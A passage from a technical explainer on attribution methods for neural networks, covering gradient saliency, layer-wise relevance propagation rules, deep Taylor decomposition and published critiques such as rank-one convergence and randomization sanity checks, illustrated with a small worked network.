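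The gradient in this argument is an average over the training set. Gradients for individual examples can be large even at a minimum, because one example may push a weight up by 0.3 while another pushes it down by 0.3. Training also often stops before reaching an exact minimum, so the average gradient may not be zero. But it still only shows how a small change to the weight would reduce the loss, and a weight can be indispensable even when no such change would help. The argument is therefore decisive against ranking weights by their average loss gradient.

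### What remains of the argument for inputs

The pruning argument does not apply to the raw gradient of a score with respect to inputs. Training adjusts weights until the average loss gradient on those weights is close to zero, but it imposes no similar condition on the score's derivative for a pixel. A small loss also doesn't by itself make the score gradient small. The argument's narrower point, that a derivative describes the effect of a small change, still applies. As the cases of saturation and absent features showed, this effect can differ greatly from the effect of removing an input or from the input's share of the score.

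Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the class score most. They then say one can expect such pixels to match the object's location. The second statement does not follow from the first, but they had some evidence for it. In a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects, they started from the pixels with the largest 5% of gradients and added neighbouring areas of similar colour. Their error rate was 46.4% with five guesses allowed per image, although their network had trained only on image labels. The winning entry, which had learned from example boxes, had an error rate of 29.9%. Large gradients evidently fall on the object often enough to help find it, but this doesn't establish that the network relied on those pixels.

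Lo and colleagues provide a more direct test, using a small network that recognised 15 people in a database of face photographs. The network had 23 feature maps, each a grid of activations produced by one learned filter. For each of five people, they ranked the maps by the gradient of that person's output, averaged over the person's photographs, and then set maps to zero one after another. Removing the ten highest-ranked maps for any of the five made the network fail almost completely. Removing the ten lowest-ranked maps left its error over all 15 people below 25%, compared with about 5% for the intact network.

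Leverage did track importance in this case, so a large gradient can sometimes mark what mattered. But the experiment compared only the two ends of one ranking, and could not show whether multiplying each gradient by the activation would have ranked the maps better. The network's activation function also kept each neuron's activation between −1 and 1, which limits how much the factor missing from the gradient can vary. A gradient is more likely to mislead when some activations are hundreds of times larger than others. There were also irregularities. For one person, removing the seven weakest maps raised the error drastically, and removing two more lowered it again.

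*Not Just A Black Box* (2016) uses a Taylor expansion, as Le Cun and colleagues did, to relate the effect of a small change in an input to the effect of removing it. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. This first-order term vanishes for a loss at a minimum, so the estimate there has to rely on the second-order term. The first-order term usually remains for a score, and it combines the score's sensitivity to the input with the input's value.

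### When leverage is what one wants to know

The gradient is an appropriate guide when the task is to adjust the input. Simonyan and colleagues produced images typical of a class by starting from a blank image and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the class score. This is similar to training, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed.

Another such task is finding fragile inputs, where a small disturbance could change the decision. Suppose that each input of the small network may be wrong by up to 0.1. Lowering all three by 0.1 gives x = (1.9, 0.4, −0.1) and reduces the score from 3.5 to 3.05. The gradient predicts this fall exactly, as 0.1 × (1.5 + 1 + 2) = 0.45. Of this, 0.2 comes from x3, which is the most fragile of the three inputs even though its share is zero.

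Leverage also matters when editing a model to correct an output with the smallest possible change to the weights. In the small network, the weight from h1 to the output has the largest gradient, 3, so lowering it by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.3. Deleting a weight is a large edit, and the relevant quantity for that is the removal effect. Even for a small edit, a gradient computed on one input applies only to that input. The weight from x3 has a gradient of zero in the example because x3 is zero, but changing that weight could alter the score for inputs where x3 is not zero. Anyone editing the model therefore also needs gradients for the examples whose outputs should stay the same.

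## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide up a decision?

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with an ordinary forward pass, which computes and stores every activation in the network. It then gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its score and works back towards the inputs one layer at a time. At each step, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each added to that neuron's total.

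Neuron i adds x_i·w_ij to the total of neuron j. The simplest propagation rule, LRP-0, therefore gives neuron i the relevance

R_i = Σ_j [x_i·w_ij / Σ_k x_k·w_kj] · R_j.

The sum over k covers every neuron that feeds j, so the fraction is neuron i's share of j's total. The sum over j adds up these shares from all the neurons that i feeds. Bach and colleagues call the relevance passed along a single connection a message. The fractions for each neuron j add up to 1, so the messages from j add up to R_j, and the total relevance is the same in every layer. This property, called conservation, is why the relevance of the inputs adds up to the score.

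Shares that add up can still mislead, as the linear classifier with contributions of +3 and −1 showed. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give an extreme case where the first pixel gets the whole score. LRP-0's shares depend on the particular network because of the proportional split.

The activation function g does not appear in the formula. It affects how active a neuron is and therefore how much relevance the neuron gets from above, but not how the algorithm divides that relevance among the neurons below. Bach and colleagues note that the rule therefore works even for activation functions that have no derivative. A ReLU neuron that is off has an activation of zero, so it gets no relevance to pass on.

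Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that when the prediction is wrong, starting the propagation from the score of another class, such as the correct one, may be more useful than starting from the score of the class the network chose.

### The small network under the basic rule

In the small network, with x = (2, 0.5, 0), the score of 3.5 consists of 3 from h1 and 0.5 from h2. These are the relevances of the two middle neurons. The table shows how LRP-0 divides them among the inputs.

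| Neuron | Relevance | Message to x1 | Message to x2 | Message to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The total at h1 is 3, with 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so x1 gets two thirds of h1's relevance. The total at h2 is 1, with 2 from x1 and −1 from x2. Because x1 contributed twice the total, its message is twice h2's relevance of 0.5, which is 1. The message to x2 is −0.5, so the two messages sum to 0.5.

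Negative relevance marks evidence against the class. The final value for x2 is positive only because the positive message it receives from h1 outweighs the negative one from h2, and a heatmap would show only the net 0.5. The sign can also flip more than once as relevance passes from the output back to the inputs. If the weight from h2 to the output were −0.5, h2 would count against the class, with a relevance of −0.5. Its message to x2 would then be +0.5, because x2 reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the score.

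The removal effects with a baseline of zero were 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so LRP-0 agrees with them on x2 and x3 but gives x1 half a point more. This is because removing x1 only lowers the activation of h2 from 1 to 0, which reduces h2's contribution to the score by 0.5 points. LRP-0 credits x1 with the full 2 that it added to the total of h2, including the part that cancelled the −1 from x2, and this adds 1 point to x1's relevance.

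### Where the relevance of a bias goes

The small network has no biases, but most trained networks do. Bach and colleagues include the bias in the denominator, dividing by the full total z_j. The inputs of neuron j then receive, between them,

R_j · (1 − b_j/z_j),

and the bias absorbs the rest. Suppose that a neuron's inputs add up to 1, its bias is 3 and its relevance is 4. The inputs get 1 and the bias keeps 3. A negative bias has the opposite effect. If the inputs add up to 4, the bias is −3 and the relevance is 1, the inputs get 4 between them, more than the neuron had. The sum over the inputs then no longer equals the score, although it would if one added the shares of all the biases.

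Some users prefer the relevance of the input to add up exactly to the network's output. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023), which applies LRP to brain scans, leaves the biases out of the backward pass for this reason. However, inputs with almost no effect can then receive a lot of relevance. For example, if a neuron has a bias of 3.99 and two inputs that contribute 0.02 and −0.01, its total is 4. If its relevance is also 4, the inputs get 0.02 and −0.01 when the denominator includes the bias. Without the bias, the denominator is 0.01 and the inputs get 8 and −4, which still add up to 4 but are each 400 times larger.

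Bach and colleagues also mention spreading the bias's share over the inputs. In this example, an equal split gives the inputs about 2.02 and 1.99, so the one that lowered the total now appears to have raised it. In a network with large biases, an exact sum therefore doesn't show that the explanation is accurate. Reporting the biases' share separately avoids these distortions, but leaves part of the score unexplained by the inputs.

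### Epsilon, gamma and positive-only rules

LRP-0 divides by a neuron's total, which can be close to zero when large positive and negative contributions cancel. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and contributions of 2 and −1.99, the messages are 200 and −199. In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, the messages do not become excessively large, because a neuron with a tiny total also has a tiny relevance. They can become so when a different rule, or a bias left out of the division, has set the relevance.

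The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε to the denominator, or subtracts it when the total is negative, so that the denominator is never close to zero:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε)] · R_j, for z_j ≥ 0.

The messages no longer add up to R_j, because ε absorbs some of the relevance, and proportionally more where the total is small. With ε = 0.5 in the first layer of the example, the denominators rise from 3 and 1 to 3.5 and 1.5, so h1 loses a seventh of its relevance and h2 loses a third. Samek and colleagues describe this as useful for removing weak or contradictory contributions from a heatmap, but a very large ε would absorb nearly all the relevance.

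The gamma rule keeps the sum intact and instead favours contributions with positive weights. Writing w⁺ for a weight when it is positive and for zero otherwise, the rule is

R_i = Σ_j [x_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_k x_k·(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺)] · R_j.

With γ = 0 this is LRP-0. With γ = 1 every positive weight counts double, so the contributions to h2 become 4 and −1 instead of 2 and −1. Both messages from h2 shrink in magnitude, to 0.67 and −0.17. The division of h1 stays the same because both of its weights are positive and double together.

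As γ grows, the rule approaches one that ignores negative weights altogether:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i·w_ij⁺ / Σ_k x_k·w_kj⁺] · R_j.

In the example, all the relevance of h2 now goes to x1, and the explanation no longer shows the evidence that x2 provided against h2. The table compares the results of using each of the four rules in the first layer and LRP-0 above that layer.

| Rule in the first layer | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
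|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 2.38 | 0.52 | 0 | 2.90 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.67 | 0.83 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Positive-only | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

If x1 is removed first and x2 second, the score drops by 2.5 and then by 1, which are the positive-only shares. The LRP-0 shares match the drops when x2 is removed first and x1 second. These matches are specific to this example, but they show how the rules differ. Both sets of shares add up to 3.5, but the rules disagree about which input's share the interaction in h2 should reduce.

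Papers usually write the positive-only rule as "alpha 1, beta 0" because it is a special case of a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. The general rule distributes α times a neuron's relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts β times its relevance from the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Bach and colleagues wrote the same rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign from the one in later papers. With α = 2 and β = 1, the messages from h2 are 1 and −0.5, as under LRP-0. But h1 has no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive share, so its messages total 6 although its relevance was 3. Software has to treat such neurons as a special case to conserve relevance.

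### Pixels, depth and gates

The gamma and positive-only rules assume that the values arriving at a layer are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. Pixels need not be, since many networks rescale them to a range such as −0.5 to 1.5. For the first layer of an image classifier, Montavon and colleagues proposed a rule that uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l_i and h_i. It replaces the contribution x_i·w_ij with

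(x_i − l_i)·w_ij for a positive weight, and (x_i − h_i)·w_ij for a negative one.

Neither expression can be negative. Under this rule, a black pixel with a negative weight can receive relevance, because the neuron would have been less active if the pixel had been bright. LRP-0 gives such a pixel no relevance when black is encoded as zero. If each input of the small network could range from 0 to 2, the pixel rule would give shares of 2.2, 1.3 and 0. Input x2 gets positive relevance even from h2, which it lowered, because its highest value would have lowered h2 further.

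Montavon and colleagues also give a rule for inputs that can take any value. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which gives 0.62, 2.50 and 0.38 in the example. The input x3 is zero, so it contributed nothing to the score, but it still gets a share because its weight is large. The shares add up to 3.5 under all of these rules except the epsilon rule.

Most users apply different rules at different depths. For an image classifier, Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only near the output, where the function is simple. LRP-0 gives noisy heatmaps when applied to a whole deep network. They use the epsilon rule in the other upper layers, the gamma or positive-only rule in the convolutional layers below, which apply small filters across the picture, and the pixel rule at the input layer. They argue that the positive and negative effects of individual pixels are hard to separate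 in the convolutional layers, so it is more practical to give relevance to groups of neighbouring pixels. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* follows a similar scheme for microscope images of tissue, with ε = 1 in the final classification layer and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

The choice of rules depends on the network. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional network for text. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest using the positive-only rule in every hidden layer by default, because it has no parameter to set. If explanation quality can be measured objectively, they advise trying several combinations of rules and keeping the best. The raw gradient has no such settings, so comparing it with tuned LRP is fair only if the tuning and the test use different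 examples.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the reasons given for these choices are vague. They quote a 2019 overview in which several of LRP's developers advise users to inspect the network's layers and to ask the human "what kind of explanation is most understandable". That question tests an explanation's plausibility to people rather than its faithfulness to the network.

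Networks that multiply two activations need an additional rule, since a product has no separate contributions to compare. An LSTM, a network that reads sequences such as sentences, multiplies a signal by a gate. The gate is a neuron with a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. The product's relevance can all go to the signal, be split in proportion to the two values, or be split equally. If the gate is 0.5, the signal is 2 and the relevance is 1, the proportional split gives 0.2 to the gate and 0.8 to the signal. Samek and colleagues, who describe these three methods, report that giving everything to the signal was clearly better in tests on standard LSTMs. They justify it by treating the gate as a connection weight whose value varies. Attention in language models involves similar products and needs rules of its own.

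### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues considered the original choice of rules mainly heuristic and proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a theory from which to derive them. An ordinary first-order Taylor decomposition would explain the whole network at once. It takes a root point x̃, an input at which the score is zero, and assigns to each input the slope at that point multiplied by the distance from it:

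R_i = ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i).

For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred, so that the two pictures differ only at the building.

Such points are hard to find for a deep network. The search is slow and may fail, and the nearest root may be an image that looks identical to the original, so that the difference between them means nothing to a person. Montavon and colleagues tried the approach on a network with one hidden layer, trained to give a score of 100 when a picture of two handwritten digits included a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the shares differed from the score by 24.5 points on average. With deep Taylor decomposition the difference was 0.0, as expected, because the rules they used conserve relevance by construction.

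Deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately. It treats the relevance of neuron j as the neuron's activation multiplied by a constant, R_j = c_j·ReLU(z_j), and looks for a point at which the total z_j is zero. Starting from the actual inputs x, one moves in some direction v until the total reaches zero. Because z_j is linear in its inputs, this happens at

x̃_i = x_i − v_i · z_j / Σ_k v_k·w_kj.

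The first-order term for input i is c_j·w_ij·(x_i − x̃_i). Substituting x̃_i gives

[v_i·w_ij / Σ_k v_k·w_kj] · R_j.

This has the same form as the propagation rules, and the direction v determines which rule it matches. Moving straight towards the origin, with v = x, gives LRP-0. Lowering only the inputs with positive weights gives the positive-only rule, and taking the shortest route gives the squared-weight rule. The epsilon rule corresponds to stopping short of the root, and the activation that remains there accounts for the lost relevance.

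The table gives the resulting reference points for h2, whose total at the actual input (2, 0.5, 0) is 1.

| Rule | Reference point for h2 | Total of h2 there | Messages to x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, −0.5, 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | (0.67, 0.17, 0) | 0.33 | 0.67, −0.33, 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | 0 | 0.67, −0.17, 0 |
| Positive-only | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |

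In the deep Taylor account, each LRP rule implies a second point besides the input, although Bach and colleagues had presented LRP as differing from Taylor methods by not needing one. This point is separate for every neuron. Choosing a propagation rule is then much like choosing a baseline, since both require deciding what counts as absence. The positive-only rule, for example, compares h2 with a case in which x1 is 1 and x2 stays at 0.5. Because x2 does not change, it gets no relevance from h2.

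Samek and colleagues regard this as a strength of LRP because it lets people design rules for each type of layer instead of guessing. They prefer epsilon and gamma to LRP-0 partly because their reference points lie closer to the data. However, some rules in use, the alpha-beta rules other than the positive-only one, have no such derivation. Montavon and colleagues also require biases to be zero or negative. For existing networks, they treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance.

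### Does the theory determine the rules?

Sixt and Landgraf argue that deep Taylor decomposition doesn't justify the confidence people place in it. They investigated why heatmaps from some of its rules barely change when the network's upper layers change, and traced the problem to the choice of root points.

Their first objection is that the rules do not keep the root point within the region around the input where the slope stays the same. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within that region. For example, a neuron computing ReLU(x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3. Its output at the origin is zero, so the origin looks like a root, but the slope there is also zero and the expansion assigns nothing to x. Montavon and colleagues required biases to be negative so that the origin would be a valid root point, but this requirement is not enough.

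To see how often this matters, Sixt and Landgraf built a random network with three layers of 10 neurons and compared the slope at the input with the slope at the root for 1,000 random inputs. With the gamma rule at γ = 1, the two slopes were equal in only 38.7% of cases. In 13.85% of cases, the root gave the same output as the original input, so the difference between the two points could not account for the score. These results are enough to refute a general guarantee, but because the network was small and untrained, they do not show how large the errors are in a trained classifier.

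The second objection is that the theory fits almost any result. In the first case, the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the layer-by-layer procedure then reduces to the network's gradient multiplied by the distance from the root, plus any relevance that remains at the root. Going layer by layer therefore adds nothing to an ordinary Taylor expansion, and the method still relies on the gradient, whose noise it was meant to avoid.

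If the root points move with the input, the procedure can produce any explanation. For a single activation a with root ã, the relevance is c·(a − ã). Continuing to the layer below requires the derivative of this relevance with respect to a, which is c·(1 − s), where s is the rate at which the root moves as a changes. The theory places no limit on s, so the choice of how the root moves can make the derivative, and therefore the relevance of the layer below, arbitrarily large or small. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory that can justify any explanation is insufficient.

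The rules used in practice treat c_j as a constant and ignore how the root moves, so each gives one definite answer. Samek and colleagues defend this approximation by arguing that c_j depends on the activations only through nested sums, which dilute the influence of any one activation. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the approximation can hold only locally, while the root stays in the same linear region, and their experiment indicates that the root often does not stay there. There is also disagreement over whether the reference points are possible inputs to a layer. Samek and colleagues state that the reference points of LRP-0, epsilon and gamma are always positive. Without biases they are never negative, but a large positive bias can push the root below zero, and ReLU activations cannot be negative.

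The objection holds against the claim that deep Taylor decomposition makes LRP trustworthy, but it doesn't show that any particular rule gives poor explanations, since a rule chosen by trial and error may still track what the network does. Later work treats the root point as a choice that needs justification. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) names the root point and the treatment of the bias as the two core design choices of the framework. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls the root point critically important and describes a method by Kindermans and colleagues for estimating it from data. The method splits each input into a signal, which varies with the output, and a distractor, which does not, and uses the distractor as the root point. This bases the choice on data, but the explanation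 then depends on that data as well as on the network.

### One modified backward pass

LRP needs about as much computation as a gradient, because each propagation step has almost the same form as a step of backpropagation. For LRP-0, the calculation in each layer is as follows:

1. Take the total z_j of each neuron from the forward pass.
2. Divide the neuron's relevance by this total, s_j = R_j/z_j.
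3. Pass these quotients back through the weights, c_i = Σ_j w_ij·s_j.
4. Multiply by the activation, R_i = x_i·c_i.

Step 3 is what backpropagation does to a signal s at a layer of weights, so standard software can perform it. The epsilon rule adds ε to the total in step 2. The gamma and positive-only rules require replacing the weights with their modified versions and recomputing the totals, which adds roughly as much computation as another forward pass. Alpha-beta rules need separate totals for the positive and negative contributions.

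With γ = 1 in the first layer of the small network, the modified totals are 6 and 3. Dividing the relevances of 3 and 0.5 by these totals gives quotients of 0.5 and 0.17. Passing the quotients back through the modified weights gives 1.33, 1.67 and 1.33, and multiplying by the inputs 2, 0.5 and 0 gives the shares of 2.67, 0.83 and 0.

Samek and colleagues say that LRP takes on the order of one backward pass of computation and that graphics processors can produce hundreds of explanations per second. They also report that classifying one image of 224 by 224 pixels with VGG-16, a common image classifier, takes 15.5 billion elementary operations. Measuring the effect of removing each pixel separately would repeat that forward pass 50,176 times.

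For LRP-0, the totals are 3 and 1 and the quotients are 1 and 0.5. Passing these quotients back gives 1.5, 1 and 2, which are the components of the small network's raw gradient. Step 4 then multiplies this gradient by the input, so in this network LRP-0 is the same as gradient times input.

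## What do the propagation rules add to gradient times input, and what do they cost?

In the small network, LRP-0 gave the same shares as gradient times input. This holds for every ReLU network if the denominators include the biases. The proof works down the network one layer at a time.

Suppose that every neuron j in some layer has the relevance

R_j = x_j · ∂f/∂x_j.

This holds at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. LRP-0 then gives neuron i in the layer below

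R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j) · x_j · ∂f/∂x_j.

If neuron j is on, its activation x_j equals its total z_j, so the two cancel and leave x_i·w_ij·∂f/∂x_j. If neuron j is off, x_j is zero and the term disappears, just as backpropagation passes no signal through a neuron that is off. What remains is

R_i = x_i · Σ_(j on) w_ij·∂f/∂x_j = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i,

by the chain rule. The relation therefore holds in the layer below as well, and so on down to the inputs.

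This identity is the main reply to the claim that LRP and gradients are fundamentally different kinds of explanation. Ancona and colleagues credit the 2016 proofs to Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues, and extend the identity to other activation functions. In their formulation, LRP with the epsilon rule is the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which uses the ratio of each neuron's output to its total input, g(z)/z, in place of the activation function's slope, g′(z).

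For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. They differ for curved functions. The hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1, has a slope of only 0.07 at z = 2, but its ratio there is 0.48, the average slope between 0 and 2. LRP is therefore less affected than the gradient when such a neuron saturates. For the sigmoid function, the ratio becomes very large near z = 0, because the output there is about 0.5. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for sigmoid networks, and they suspect that these large ratios are the reason.

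The equality with gradient times input also requires ε to be negligible. A larger ε multiplies the signal through each active ReLU neuron by z/(z + ε). With ε = 0.5 in the first layer of the small network, the modified gradient is (1.19, 1.05, 1.33) instead of (1.5, 1, 2).

### Two sources of LRP's advantage

If LRP does better than the raw gradient in a test, the improvement can come from multiplying by the input or from the other rules reducing noise. A fair test of the propagation rules also includes gradient times input, because a comparison with the raw gradient alone cannot separate these two effects.

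The noise comes from cancellation. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9, for a total of 1. LRP-0 passes 10 times the neuron's relevance to one input and −9 times to the other, so the total absolute relevance grows by a factor of 19. If this happens in many layers, the map fills with large positive and negative values that nearly cancel. The gamma rule with γ = 1 reduces the two multiples to 1.82 and −0.82, and the positive-only rule reduces them to 1 and 0.

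### What multiplying by the input leaves unsolved

Any rule with x_i as a factor, including LRP-0 and the epsilon, gamma and positive-only rules, gives no relevance to an input of zero. The pixel rule can give such an input relevance. In the small network, x3's zero relevance matches the effect of removing it when the baseline is zero, but not when the baseline is one.

Multiplying by the input also copies the image's structure into the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient. They report that the input's structure dominates such products, especially for sparse images such as handwritten digits on a black background. A product map can therefore show a crisp digit even if the gradient is pure noise. Ancona and colleagues consider it unclear how much of the sharpness of these maps comes from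 the original image.

Saturation remains a problem too. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is saturated at x = 2, where its slope is zero, so gradient times input is zero. LRP-0 also gives the input zero relevance, because the middle neuron, ReLU(1 − x), is off and receives none. The entire score is assigned to the output neuron's bias of 1. The epsilon, gamma and positive-only rules don't solve this, because none of them gives relevance to a neuron that is off.

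A related method, DeepLIFT, handles this case by comparing every neuron's activation with its activation for a baseline input. Its basic rule replaces the slope of each activation function with the change in output divided by the change in total. With a baseline of x = 0, the middle neuron's total changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, a ratio of 0.5. The two weights on the path are both −1 and the input has changed by 2, so x receives (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) × 2 = 1, the full rise in the score. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline matches LRP with the epsilon rule if the network has no biases and its activation functions output zero at zero. The two methods give different results for the saturated function because it has biases.

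### Losing track of the output

The positive-only rule prevents relevance from growing through cancellation, but over many layers it can produce nearly the same map whichever output one explains. A network with three neurons in each layer illustrates both problems. From the values x1, x2 and x3 in the layer below, its neurons compute

ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 2·x3), ReLU(2·x2 + x3 − 2·x1) and ReLU(2·x3 + x1 − 2·x2).

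If all three inputs are 1, every neuron in every layer has an activation of 1. The table gives the three inputs' shares for two of the outputs, both of which have a score of 1.

| Rule | Layers | Shares for output 1 | Shares for output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | 2, 1, −2 | −2, 2, 1 |
| LRP-0 | 5 | −258, −142, 401 | 401, −258, −142 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 |
| Positive-only | 5 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.30, 0.37 |

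After five layers, LRP-0 divides a score of 1 into shares in the hundreds. Because the inputs are 1, these shares equal the raw gradient, and they are correct as derivatives. Lowering x3 by 0.0025 would reduce output 1 to zero. The positive-only shares have become almost equal and hardly distinguish one output from another.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain this loss of information with matrices. In each layer, the positive-only rule multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Each column contains the fractions of its relevance that one neuron passes down. The whole backward pass multiplies by the product of these matrices, and each column of that product is a non-negative weighted sum of the columns of the matrix nearest the input. Further layers mix the columns again, so they point in more and more similar directions.

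Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c. Multiplying this matrix by any list of relevances gives a multiple of c, so the choice of output can change the map's overall size but not its pattern. The proof excludes cases in which the matrices approach one that has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Two columns are at right angles when two neurons draw on completely separate inputs. Convolutional layers are close to this exception because each filter covers only a small area, and their convergence across the whole picture is slower.

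Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in trained networks by twice replacing the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers. They compared the two results at lower layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For the two outputs in the table, the positive-only rule raises the similarity from 0.4 after one layer to 0.99 after five. In a trained six-layer network, the median for this rule was above 0.999999. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge. Alpha-beta rules allow negative entries, but the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 still converged. Large enough values of α and β prevented convergence but made the maps rather noisy.

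Using LRP-0 near the output and another rule below, as LRP's developers recommend, only partly solves the problem. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP-0 in the final dense layers, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below, and alpha-beta rules in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the upper layers could then make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but could not change which details stood out within them. The maps still converged on ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network with only one dense layer at the top.

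### Maps that look alike for every class

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already observed this problem in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They applied LRP to the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, using the pixel rule in the first layer and the positive-only rule in the layers above it. For each photograph, they made maps for the three most probable classes and for ten classes chosen at random from the top 100. These maps were almost identical, marking the object in the foreground whichever class the score belonged to.

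Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converged scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because standard image collections show only one class of object per picture.

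The two groups disagree about the cause. Gu and colleagues attribute it to the pattern of active neurons and the pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each area. This pattern decides which pixels can receive any relevance, and it is the same for every class. But LRP-0 uses the same pattern and its maps do not converge, so the pattern alone cannot explain the convergence. The rank-one argument explains the difference between the two rules.

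As a remedy, Gu and colleagues subtract a second map that represents everything except the target class. Contrastive LRP computes

max(0, R − R_dual),

where R is the ordinary map for the class. To obtain R_dual, one version gives the same total score to all the other classes in equal parts and propagates it down. Another version reverses the signs of the target class's weights in the last layer. Because relevance is conserved, both maps have the same total, and the subtraction cancels what they share.

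In the five-layer example, subtracting the positive-only map for output 2 from the map for output 1 leaves −0.04, 0.07 and −0.04. Replacing the negative values with zero leaves only x2. The result looks specific to output 1, but it depends on the small remainder left after the two maps almost cancel. The same subtraction with LRP-0 gives −659, 116 and 543, so x3 has the largest positive value instead. Sixt and colleagues object that the contrastive method does not fix the convergence, because most of the details that distinguish the classes have disappeared before the subtraction.

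### Randomizing the network

A map that explains what a network has learned should change if one destroys the learning. Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests of this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, working from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

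The raw gradient passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative signals to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps of photographs changed little as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signed values lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers became random. The absolute values stayed correlated, and a bird was still recognisable in the maps, as one would expect if the picture supplies much of the visible structure.

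Adebayo and colleagues did not test the positive-only rule. Sixt and colleagues tested it on VGG-16 and found that the rule's maps remained nearly identical to the originals even after they randomized convolutional layers as well as the dense ones. They conclude that a method that ignores the last layer cannot faithfully explain a prediction, because that layer determines which class the network predicts.

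Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, object to using these tests to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They start from a conflict between the randomization tests and the results of blurring the regions that each map marked as most important. In the blurring experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP identified regions that mattered more to the classifier than those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. But Guided Backpropagation and LRP had done worse in the randomization tests.

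Their explanation begins with the similarity measure. SSIM includes the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so this factor is close to zero as well. A method that produced only noise would therefore get an excellent result, and a noisy gradient map benefits from the same effect.

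They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomization. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above can make the network respond to it. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. According to their theorem, if one group of neurons has activations at least ten times larger than those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights. In residual networks, the connections that add each layer's input to its output bypass the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so the map should have stayed similar too.

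These arguments are convincing against ranking methods by how much their maps change. They do not resolve the concern about the positive-only rule, because noise can explain the gradient's high score but not why that rule's maps hardly change. They also do not address the maps that look alike for different classes of the same intact network. The blurring test cannot settle the question either, because in a photograph with one main object, a map that highlights the object will do well even if it would have been the same for any class. Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing the weights should affect an explanation, and recommend using the randomization test only to check whether it does.

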